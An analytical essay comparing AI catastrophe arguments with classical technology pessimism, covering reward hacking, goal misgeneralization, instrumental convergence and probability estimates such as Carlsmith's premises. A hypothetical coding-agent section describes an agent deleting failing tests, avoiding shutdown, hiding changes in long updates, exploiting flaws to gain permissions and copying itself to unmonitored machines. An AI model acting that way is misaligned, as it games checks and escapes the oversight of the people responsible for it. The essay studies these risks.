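# Whether AI Risk Arguments Inherit the Weaknesses of Classical Technology Pessimism

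## Classical technology pessimism and the charges against it

Classical technology pessimism is the view that modern technology, taken as a whole, threatens human freedom or human survival. A loose group of European thinkers developed it between the 1940s and the 1980s: Jacques Ellul in France, and the German-born philosophers Martin Heidegger, Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas. Critics accused them of treating the future as settled, longing for a world of craftsmen, distrusting ordinary voters and shielding their theories from evidence.

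Much more recently, people have argued that highly capable AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Opponents make much the same complaints about them as about the classical technology pessimists. Whether those complaints are fair to the newer arguments depends on exactly what the older authors claimed and which of those claims the complaints undermine.

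### What the older critics claimed

Ellul (1954), a sociologist and theologian, used the word "technique" in *The Technological Society* for all methods that people arrive at rationally and refine for the greatest efficiency, in every field. Technique includes machines, propaganda and vocational guidance. He also counted magic as a technique in the strict sense, since the magician follows a fixed procedure to secure a set result. He worried that in the modern period efficiency had stopped serving other values and had become the value by which people judge everything else. The philosopher Nolen Gertz, writing in Commonweal in 2023, gives the example of Hollywood screenwriters, whose employers increasingly rate them by how efficiently they produce profitable work rather than by the work's quality. In politics, Ellul argued, ministers cannot judge technical matters without technicians, and most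 technicians have no wish to rule, so in the end nobody governs. He listed six characteristics of modern technique, including its autonomy from human purposes. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, treats Ellul's account as an extension of Max Weber's sociology of rationalization, the spread of calculated procedure at the expense of custom and conviction.

Heidegger cared less about what machines do than about how people who live among them see the world. His essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, first published in 1954, contrasts an old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, for which the river is a supplier of water pressure. He called things kept on call in this way, such as stockpiled coal or an airliner waiting on the runway, "standing-reserve", and he called the modern way of seeing that turns everything into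 standing-reserve "enframing". He thought this happened to people too, and pointed to talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. For him, the main danger was that people would lose every other way of understanding the world and themselves, rather than that machines might kill them, and he thought this danger had already arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he regarded technology's grip on society as a symptom of a wrongheaded attitude toward Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries, which makes his argument hard to use in support of worries about a particular device.

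Horkheimer and Adorno, leading figures of the Frankfurt School of social theory, wrote in American exile during the Second World War. They criticized instrumental reason, which looks for the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening chapter of their *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), begins with Francis Bacon's hope that knowledge would make humanity the master of nature. It argues that people who learn to know things only so far as they can manipulate them end up treating one another the same way. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) applied this idea to the affluent society of the postwar decades. He argued that industry produces wants along with the goods that satisfy them, until people "find their soul in their automobile" and no longer wish for anything different. In his view, a worker and a boss who enjoy the same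 television program are still unequal, but they now share the needs that keep the existing order in place, so opposition fades with little use of force.

Anders and Jonas had both studied under Heidegger. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), Anders described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but nobody can picture or grieve for that many deaths, so conscience gives no warning in proportion to the act. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas drew an ethical conclusion from a similar mismatch. He argued that older moral codes dealt with neighbors and near consequences, whereas modern technology affects distant generations and the whole biosphere, and people cannot foresee all that they have the power to do. He proposed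 a duty to act only in ways compatible with the lasting existence of genuine human life, and he thought fear could help people discover what that duty requires. These two are the closest to the present worry about AI because they feared human extinction as well as a worse human life.

### Tool or way of life

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003) gives a widely used classification of these positions. It sorts theories by whether they see technology as neutral or as carrying values, and by whether they hold that people can decide how it develops or that it follows its own laws, which people merely carry out.

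| | Technology develops by its own laws | People can control its development |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism: technical advance drives history, usually for the better | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever ends its users choose |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantivism: technology imposes a way of life, whatever its users intend | Critical theory: technology can support several ways of life, and people can choose among them |

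Instrumentalism, the common-sense view, treats technology as a means that can serve different users' ends. Feenberg illustrates it with the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", on which a gun is a means equally available to the bank robber and the police officer. Substantivism holds that technology carries its own values and shapes society by them, whatever its users intend. Feenberg explains the difference by comparing money with religion. Money, at least at first sight, fits into any way of life because it can buy almost anything, whereas a religion commits its followers to one way of life and rules out others. Substantivists think technology is more like religion. They hold that a society that adopts technology to pursue its old goals faster will end up replacing them with new ones, above all efficiency and power.

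Feenberg names Heidegger as the most famous substantivist and also classes Ellul as one. Marcuse fits the category less well, because he wrote that the machine's power is only the stored-up power of human beings and that the political trend might be reversed. This brings him closer to critical theory, which is where Feenberg, once Marcuse's student, places himself, so Feenberg's classification is not neutral. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, he states the underlying question as whether people must submit to the logic of machinery or can redesign technology to serve them better. He argues for redesign by comparing technology to the economy, which people a century ago believed to obey inflexible laws and which democratic governments now try to steer. He also cites email, which skilled users introduced although the internet's designers had not planned for it.

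He agrees with the substantivists that technology is never neutral. Supplying a population with guns, for example, creates a different society from disarming it. But he disagrees with them about whether technology's values are the same everywhere. Essentialism is the belief that they are, because all technology has one nature from which its effects follow. A person can reject neutrality without accepting essentialism.

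### Five charges

Much of the case against the classical authors comes from inside their own tradition. Marcuse studied with Heidegger from 1928 to 1932 and broke with him permanently in 1948 over Heidegger's support for Nazism. Feenberg studied with Marcuse in the late 1960s. The Heidegger scholar Iain Thomson recounts this history in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000), a reply to Feenberg. Thomson accepts some of the charges against Heidegger and rejects others, so his reply is a useful check on both sides.

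Feenberg's central complaint in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* is that Heidegger is an essentialist, who explains whatever modern technology does by a single underlying pattern, enframing. Feenberg argues, roughly, that a description that fits every modern technology equally well cannot separate the good ones from the bad. He writes that Heidegger, at his level of abstraction, "cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs". People who want to reform technology need to make that distinction, and the theory gives them no criteria for it. Feenberg's objection is to a form of reasoning and not just to Heidegger, since he makes a similar one to Jürgen Habermas, a later Frankfurt School philosopher with very different politics.

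Thomson answers that Feenberg has misread the word "essence". By enframing, Heidegger meant the way things show up for people in the present epoch, not a category that includes turbines and radio transmitters as the category of trees includes oaks and beeches. Since epochs pass, this reading removes the suspicion that Heidegger believed in a timeless nature of technology. It is much less help to someone deciding between a power reactor and a warhead. Heidegger mentions in half a sentence that atomic energy can serve destruction or peaceful use, then continues as if the difference did not matter.

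Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Marcuse accused Heidegger of a "hopeless heteronomism", meaning that he had given up on people's capacity to choose their own ends, and Feenberg developed the accusation into an argument. If technology follows a logic that nobody can steer, reform is pointless and people can only withdraw or wait. Heidegger held that technology does follow such a logic. But when work loses its skill or mass culture declines, people have made specific technical choices along the way and could have made different ones. Heidegger's premise is therefore false, and it discourages people who might act. His own words support the charge of fatalism. He wrote that no commission of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could brake or direct history in the atomic age, and in his last interview he said that only a god can save us. Ellul has faced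 the same complaint so often that Elwell calls technological determinism a "standard charge" against him.

Defenders of Heidegger and Ellul can also cite texts. Heidegger wrote that the destiny he had in mind is "never a fate that compels", and Thomson cites the Amish as an example of the free relation to technology that Heidegger recommended. They study a new device, sometimes for years, before deciding whether it will hold the community together. Some leave their cell phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt life at home. Gertz argues that Ellul's pessimism came from seeing that human decisions do drive technical progress. Ellul thought there were three ways out: nuclear war, divine intervention, or people recognizing what they had made. He wrote his books to encourage the last.

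These replies show that neither man was a strict fatalist, but a weaker complaint still stands. Heidegger also wrote that human activity can never directly counter the danger. By leaving people free to think differently while denying that anything they do will help, he concedes much of Feenberg's point. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, still finds value in stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to act swiftly on gene editing and AI, though Marcuse would have asked what should come next.

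The charge of nostalgia is that an author condemns modern technology by comparing it with a selective picture of an earlier way of making things. Such a condemnation reveals more about the author's taste than about technology. Feenberg says that Heidegger aroused his suspicion by contrasting a pious Greek silversmith making a chalice with a destructive modern dam. Ellul is more open to the charge. He praises the ancient Greeks for declining to put their science to practical use and calls their attitude "an apex of civilization and intelligence". In the same passage he mentions, in a parenthesis, that they despised manual labor because they kept slaves.

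Heidegger, however, disowned any wish to revive the past, and Feenberg grants that Heidegger rejected technical regression. Horkheimer and Adorno did not idealize an earlier age either. In *The Concept of Enlightenment* they call magic "bloody untruth" and find the will to dominate already present in Homer. openDemocracy's *It only needs all*, an essay on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* at seventy, interprets them as saying that technical rationality does good only when people tie it to the goal of full lives for everyone. On this reading, they fault modernity for failing to keep its own promise.

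The charge of hostility to democracy is aimed at both Heidegger's politics and his philosophy of technology. He gave speeches supporting Hitler in 1933 and 1934 and later refused Marcuse's request for a public apology. Thomson, who defends him against the charges of essentialism and fatalism, concedes his "excessively dim view of democracy" and thinks it left no room in his thought for putting technology under popular control.

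The other charge is that the pessimists' reasoning leads to authoritarian conclusions, and Marcuse is its natural target. He held that the system shapes people's wants, down to their instincts. If so, what they buy and vote for does not show what they would want if they were free, and their consent cannot justify the society they live in. It then seems to follow that someone who sees more clearly must decide for them. In a polemical 1970 book on Marcuse, Alasdair MacIntyre asked how he had acquired the right to tell other people what their true needs were. Marcuse had already written that no tribunal can justly claim the right to decide which needs people should have, and that individuals must answer for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". Since he also held that they were not free, he left nobody he would accept as qualified to decide. Ellul's position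 is different, because he reported the death of democracy without recommending it. Jonas drew the charge by considering what a well-intentioned tyranny might achieve in an emergency.

None of these critics makes the full charge of untestability alone. One premise comes from Karl Popper, who debated Adorno over the methods of social science in 1961. Popper held that a theory no conceivable observation could contradict has not passed a test when it agrees with actual observations. The other premise is that the classical authors could explain away contrary evidence. Feenberg comes close to saying this when he explains why he will not argue from examples of cultural difference in technology. He expects that his opponents could dismiss any such example as trivial, or as a lag that further progress will erase. The classical texts contain similar reasoning. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that any intellectual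 resistance enlightenment meets "merely increases its strength". Marcuse treated people's contentment as a more advanced stage of their alienation, so happy workers would confirm his theory even more strongly than unhappy ones.

This charge is hardest to sustain against Ellul, because he made forecasts. Elwell tries to check them against the past sixty years and judges that the theory has held up well. He cites the growth of large public and private organizations, and the surveillance and data that now extend their reach. These trends are some evidence for the theory, but they equally support Weber, who described the rise of bureaucracy decades before Ellul. They therefore do little to confirm the bolder claim that technique has escaped human control altogether.

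### The AI argument and the test of inheritance

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts with how developers build AI systems. They train a system by reinforcing behavior that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the goals it ends up pursuing may differ from the ones they had in mind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. A misaligned system that can do little is a nuisance, but companies are building systems that plan and act by themselves over long tasks. An agent with almost any goal will do better at it with more resources and without interference, so a misaligned system that could outplan and outmaneuver people would have reason to resist correction, and it might succeed. People would then have lost control of it, possibly for good, and this could lead to human extinction.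 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) are well-known book-length versions of the argument. A skeptic can doubt any one of these steps without doubting the rest, and many proponents claim only that the outcome is likely enough to be worth preventing.

The vocabulary that AI risk arguments share with the older books can mislead. Ellul too said that machines had become autonomous, but he meant that people had stopped asking what machines were for. No machine in his account has a goal or makes a plan. Gertz, applying Ellul to ChatGPT, concludes that people should worry more about technique than about AI. A defender of the AI argument could accept everything Ellul wrote about efficiency and still think people should worry more about AI.

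A charge against classical technology pessimism applies to the AI argument only if it was justified against the older authors and the AI argument shares the feature that justified it. A similar tone, or even a similar conclusion, is not enough to show that the charge applies.

The charge of nostalgia can fail on either condition. It was never sound against Marcuse, who hoped that mechanization would release people from toil into a "yet uncharted realm of freedom beyond necessity". A resemblance to Marcuse is therefore no reason to call AI researchers nostalgic. The charge has real support in Ellul's pages on the Greeks, where he uses a lost age as a standard for judging the present. But no premise about training, goals or control refers to a lost age. Even if a particular writer on AI longs for the world before computers, the argument does not depend on that longing.

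Critics need to check both conditions for each author, since a charge that is true of Heidegger may not be true of Marcuse. Even if the conditions are not met, the AI argument may still have the fault in question. It might be untestable, for example, for reasons unrelated to Adorno. A critic who thinks so has to find the fault in the AI argument itself and cannot rely on criticism of the older books.

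## Technology as a whole or named mechanisms

Heidegger distinguished an old windmill from a dam, but his theory gave him no way to distinguish the dam from a modern wind farm. Both count as enframing because both treat a natural force as a source of electricity, even though only the dam floods a valley. This is why Feenberg found the theory useless for reform. If the AI argument is essentialist in the same way, it should be equally useless to an engineer who wants to build safer AI.

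### The empirical turn

Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, also philosophers of technology, made their own versions of Feenberg's objection. Philosophers call the resulting move from Technology in general to particular devices the "empirical turn".

In the chapter "One Size Fits All" of *Heidegger's Technologies*, Ihde uses a counterexample from music to argue that more machinery does not always mean a poorer relation to the world. A harpist's fingers touch the strings, while harpsichords and pianos put a mechanism in between, and some critics mourned the loss. But a pianist can play both softly and loudly, and Ihde thinks the piano is plainly more expressive than the classical harp. A review of *Heidegger's Technologies* agrees that many technologies do not fit Heidegger's account of modern technology.

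In *What Things Do*, Verbeek accuses Heidegger and Karl Jaspers of an error in reasoning he calls "transcendentalism". They identify the preconditions for modern technology, then describe those preconditions as if they were the technology itself. Perhaps people must see a river as a supply of energy before they will dam it, but that way of seeing does not explain how many villages the reservoir floods or who gets the electricity.

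Feenberg's most detailed case is about computer networks. Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher influenced by Heidegger, had argued that people who meet through a network become disposable to one another, like water from a faucet. In 1995 Feenberg studied an online group for people with ALS, a fatal disease that causes paralysis. About 500 patients and caregivers read its messages. Members discussed sex and dying frankly, which Feenberg thinks may have been partly because of the distance between them. They also sent the national ALS society a list of priorities. Nobody could have predicted this from Borgmann's general account of devices. Feenberg does not reject general theories, though, and he complains that some case studies lose sight of modern technology altogether.

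### Four mechanisms and one coding agent

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software. The agent reads a bug report and edits the code, then a program runs automated tests. The company wants software that works, but the agent receives more reward when more tests pass.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reports three ways in which a reward can miss what its designer intended. It can give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure one property as a stand-in for another, or measure the right property over too narrow a range of cases. The coding agent's reward could go wrong in all three ways. It might favor speed over security, it treats passing tests as a stand-in for working, and the tests cover only some inputs. If the tests check ten inputs, the agent can write a program that only looks up the ten expected answers. This is reward hacking,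 which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was for. Training on a measurable substitute for what the company wants produces behavior that suits the substitute. Engineers can intervene by keeping some tests secret or by paying people to read a sample of the code.

Better tests do not determine which goal the agent learns. Suppose the engineers close every loophole, so that throughout training the tests pass only when the code works. An agent that aims at working code and an agent that aims at a clean test report then behave identically and earn the same reward, so training favors neither. After release, a customer lets the agent edit the tests, which it could never do in training. An agent that aims at working code still repairs the program, but one that aims at a clean report may delete the failing tests instead.

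Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions because the agent stays competent, as Fourie notes, and skillfully pursues the wrong goal. Here the score was correct for every situation in training, but the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only in those situations. Engineers can widen the range of training situations, for instance by letting the agent edit tests and penalizing it when it cheats. They can also test it before release with planted opportunities to cheat, or examine the model's internal workings for signs of the goal it learned.

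Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists power, resources and the ability to survive. If a customer tells a coding agent to get every test passing by Friday, the agent will need computing time and permissions, and it cannot finish if someone shuts it down on Wednesday. It therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody gave it a wish to live. This is true whether it aims for working code or just a clean test report, although only an agent with the wrong goal has something to lose from an engineer who wants to correct that goal.

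An agent may not pursue a means even when it would be useful. The agent has to plan far enough ahead to find the means, the means has to be available in its environment, and other training may have taught the agent to leave such means alone. Fourie makes this dependence explicit with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which a condition is necessary only if some end is to be achieved. He compares an AI system to a bed, whose purpose comes from its makers and users and not from the wood. On his account, a system tends to gather resources because it pursues an end that people gave it, for a long time and in a particular environment, and not because of the nature of silicon or algorithms. An engineer can therefore weaken the tendency by assigning shorter tasks, capping the agent's resources, or training it so that an interruption does not reduce its reward. Fourie doubts that technical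 fixes can remove such tendencies altogether and recommends managing them.

The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If sufficiently intelligent agents always came to share human values, the rest of the argument would matter much less. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the thesis contradicts a Kantian tradition in ethics, on which a more rational being is better at understanding morality and acting on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in a 2024 interview that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values.

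The AI argument needs only the claim that training for ability does not guarantee good goals, which is weaker than the full thesis. The coding agent might explain accurately why deleting tests is dishonest and still delete them, if training had rewarded doing so. A Kantian can answer that such an agent is not fully rational, and that may be right, but the agent could still be very good at breaking into computers.

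Even with a bad goal and a reason to protect it, the agent is only a nuisance if a reviewer notices the missing tests and restores them. Serious danger requires a capability advantage, meaning the agent can do things that the people and safeguards around it cannot detect or stop. It might prevent correction by burying the deletion in a very long update, exploiting a security flaw to reach the account that controls its permissions, or copying itself to a machine that nobody monitors. Engineers can guard against this without knowing the agent's goal by giving it access only to what the task requires, logging its actions and keeping its changes reversible.

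These remedies address different problems. Secret tests improve a flawed scoring measure but may do little about goal misgeneralization, while restricted access helps even when training has gone wrong in a way nobody understands. The mechanisms also apply to some AI systems more than others. Extra resources are of little use to a program that translates single sentences and has no access to anything else, but of great use to an agent that works for a month with a company's passwords.

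Even opponents of the AI risk argument rank designs this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that reinforcement learning is notorious for misalignment when it optimizes a single objective over a long period. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle the same targets for points and never finish the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Heidegger's theory did not allow for this kind of disagreement about how bad a particular design is.

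### Superintelligence as an essence

Some proponents of AI risk arguments don't name a mechanism. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, the danger came from misaligned goals and the subgoals that serve them. In another six, from four speakers, it came from the intelligence gap alone. These four argued that once AI surpasses people, they cannot control it, because a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. This argument does not depend on how developers train the system or what it can access.

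Swoboda and colleagues set out the longer argument carefully, but they fall back on the shorter one to answer the objection that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI system. Such a system would depend on people for chips and electricity, and Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. In reply, Swoboda and colleagues cite Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". These domains include planning and persuasion. They infer that the system could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off.

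This reasoning rules out every safeguard, because the definition of superintelligence already includes whatever ability would defeat it. Verbeek's complaint about Heidegger applies here almost unchanged, because a description at the most general level has replaced an account of the thing itself. Bostrom, whom *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, chose not to specify how a superintelligence is implemented. That is reasonable in a definition, but an engineer cannot use it to choose between two designs. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one", and the definition alone supports no other advice.

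According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence think nobody can predict precisely what it would do, but are confident that the loss of control would be permanent. These beliefs are compatible, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. But the beginner knows the rules of chess and how such games usually end, while a definition of superintelligence provides no comparable knowledge of power grids or armies.

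Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the term "AI", which she argues people use as if it named a coherent set of technologies when it does not. This is a good reason to distrust sentences that begin "AI will". It does not weaken the coding agent example, because the score, the permissions and the deleted tests would be the same if the word "AI" were removed throughout.

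### Intelligence, power and specific abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, want to replace "intelligence" with capability and power. They object to pictures that place mice, people and future AI systems along a single line, because nobody has defined such a scale or measured anything on it. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think it matters far more for judging AI's effects. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate.

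*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides the argument that superintelligence leads to catastrophe into two steps. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably grow indefinitely. They think people who fear superintelligence give up too early on keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely entirely on aligning systems that already have it. They would instead try to prevent that gain in power with restricted access, monitoring and automatic shutoffs. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. It adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

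The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar worry when someone asked him to define intelligence and he answered that it was the ability to achieve goals across many domains. He admits in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that, by that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Political leaders are powerful largely because many people accept their authority, and physicists do not run the world. Patel grants that an AI system could seek power, but he doubts that training it to excel at coding brings it much closer to having any.

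Defenders of the AI argument can concede nearly all of this, because they need only a list of abilities, not a single scale of intelligence. A reader's comment under Patel's essay makes the case with thousands of nearly identical copies of one system, which combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and work together on the same goals. The coding agent would need less than that. It would have to find security flaws, conceal what it was doing and copy itself, but it wouldn't have to understand physics. Bostrom himself allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. Fourie describes evaluations that already measure self-copying, persuasion and deception separately. A company also gives an agent some authority when it gives the agent its passwords.

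Talking about specific abilities also helps with a logical problem. In a 2022 paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control concerns general intelligence, which might include the capacity to reconsider one's goals. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for skill at choosing means to a goal. An argument about hacking and concealment can use this second sense throughout.

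Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They make an exception for tasks like chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner can do little except defer to the machine. They think few important tasks are like this, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is narrow. They discount experiments in which an AI system persuades people to give money to charity, because people often do that anyway. An agent that persuaded a busy employee to approve a routine-looking request would not contradict the prediction either, and such an approval might be all the coding agent needed. The comparison also assumes that the AI people use is reliable. If the company checks the agent's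 code with another model trained on the same faulty score, that model may have learned to favor the same clean report.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system with badly wrong goals would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. In their example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, so its owners shut it down and redesign it. This is a good answer to the fear that a powerful machine might take its orders too literally. It works less well against goal misgeneralization, because an agent with the wrong goal can behave perfectly in every early test, and it does not cover an agent that behaves well only until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the danger of such deception but treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the system's internals.

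The remaining dispute is narrower and concerns how well particular safeguards would hold against particular abilities. Either side could be wrong. Someone who argues from specific abilities has to say which ones a system has, what access people will give it and why the planned safeguards would fail. If restricting the coding agent's permissions would stop it, the argument fails for that agent. The charge of essentialism is justified against anyone who rejects such a result and insists that a superintelligence would have found a way around the restriction.

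## What probability estimates add to the argument

Someone who argues from specific abilities claims that several things could go wrong together, but need not be sure of any of them. Many people in the field express their overall confidence as a percentage called "P(doom)", their estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The classical technology pessimists gave no such estimates. Ellul, for example, named three ways out of the technical society but gave no odds, so a reader cannot tell whether he thought people had a fair chance of recognizing what they had made or almost none.

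Anyone who gives a probability below 100% admits that the warning may be wrong. If they calculate it from estimates for separate premises, critics can see which premise affects the result most and dispute that one. A government can also weigh the figure against the drawbacks of acting. These benefits depend on someone being able to explain where the number came from, which critics say nobody can do.

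### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt at an explanation is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from control over people. Carlsmith asked how likely such systems are, by 2070, to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could be worth). He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

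| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
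| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the total is a product, changing one figure changes the total in the same proportion. A reader who puts the third premise at 80%, twice Carlsmith's figure, gets a total of 10.3%, while one who puts it at 10% gets 1.3%. Certainty about the last premise would add only a quarter of a percentage point.

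The first premise matters less than the public argument about it would suggest. A reader who is sure that people can build such systems would replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. A more cautious reader might consult the expert panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and, if so, a 75% chance that they would agree by 2065. Together these imply roughly a 60% chance by 2065, close to Carlsmith's 65%, though the panel's definition requires a system to beat most professionals in every desk job, while his requires ability in only some set of powerful tasks.

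But the estimates for the premises aren't independent. One of Carlsmith's reasons for giving the third premise only 40% was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive much sooner than he expected, that reason weakens, so a reader who raises the first estimate should probably raise the third as well.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise estimates he had revised. He had already called the original figure unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and it ranged from about 1% using his lowest figures for the premises to about 40% using his highest. He also worried that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

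A long chain of premises may also produce a total that is too low. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely. If a cautious person never goes above 90%, ten premises multiply to at most 35% and twenty to at most 12%, even when every premise is practically certain. People judging the fifth premise also find it hard to imagine that the first four have come true. Someone picturing today's world may doubt that AI could disempower humanity, but Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people failed to prevent it. The conclusion might also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody deploys a dangerous system that didn't look attractive.

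Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he describes. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because he had spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately made the two versions agree. A shorter argument isn't automatically more reliable either, since a single premise such as "AI will take over" hides the steps that have to happen for it to be true.

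### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers turned the exercise around and asked what would have to go right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways that humanity might survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** researchers never manage to build extremely powerful systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** the systems' goals keep them from destroying people.
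- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. An "alignment fan", who is fairly hopeful about alignment and gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, still arrives at 21.6%.

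Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose someone thinks that a plateau of either kind is 80% likely. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time if powerful systems did arrive. This is a useful challenge to optimists who have only criticized other people's disaster scenarios. They may have a good answer, but it must be about a particular safeguard.

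The agreement with Carlsmith's 5% is less impressive than it looks, because the two estimates cover different periods and different outcomes. Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, whereas *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years. A 3,000-year technical plateau is much harder to imagine than a 50-year one. Small risks also add up, so an independent one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years. *AI Survival Stories* also includes terrorists' misuse of AI, which Carlsmith left out. It excludes a future in which AI systems govern but let people run their own lives, which Carlsmith's last two premises would probably count as a catastrophe.

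The same multiplication turns moderate disagreements about individual safeguards into an enormous one about the chance of destruction. If the optimist gives every safeguard a 90% chance of working and the pessimist gives each 10%, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, though neither has to hold a bizarre view of any single safeguard. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which only rises from 34% to 99.99%.)

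### What surveys and tournaments found

The most cited survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% to nearly the same question before hearing the speakers.

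Forecasting tournaments try to improve on surveys by making people defend their estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with cash prizes for accuracy and good arguments, but few changed their minds. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events over a year or two. The median expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

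A later project paired skeptics about AI risk with people worried about it and looked for events that would settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found the median pair 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions that could be resolved by 2030 would probably narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points, so most of the disagreement isn't about what AI will do in the next few years.

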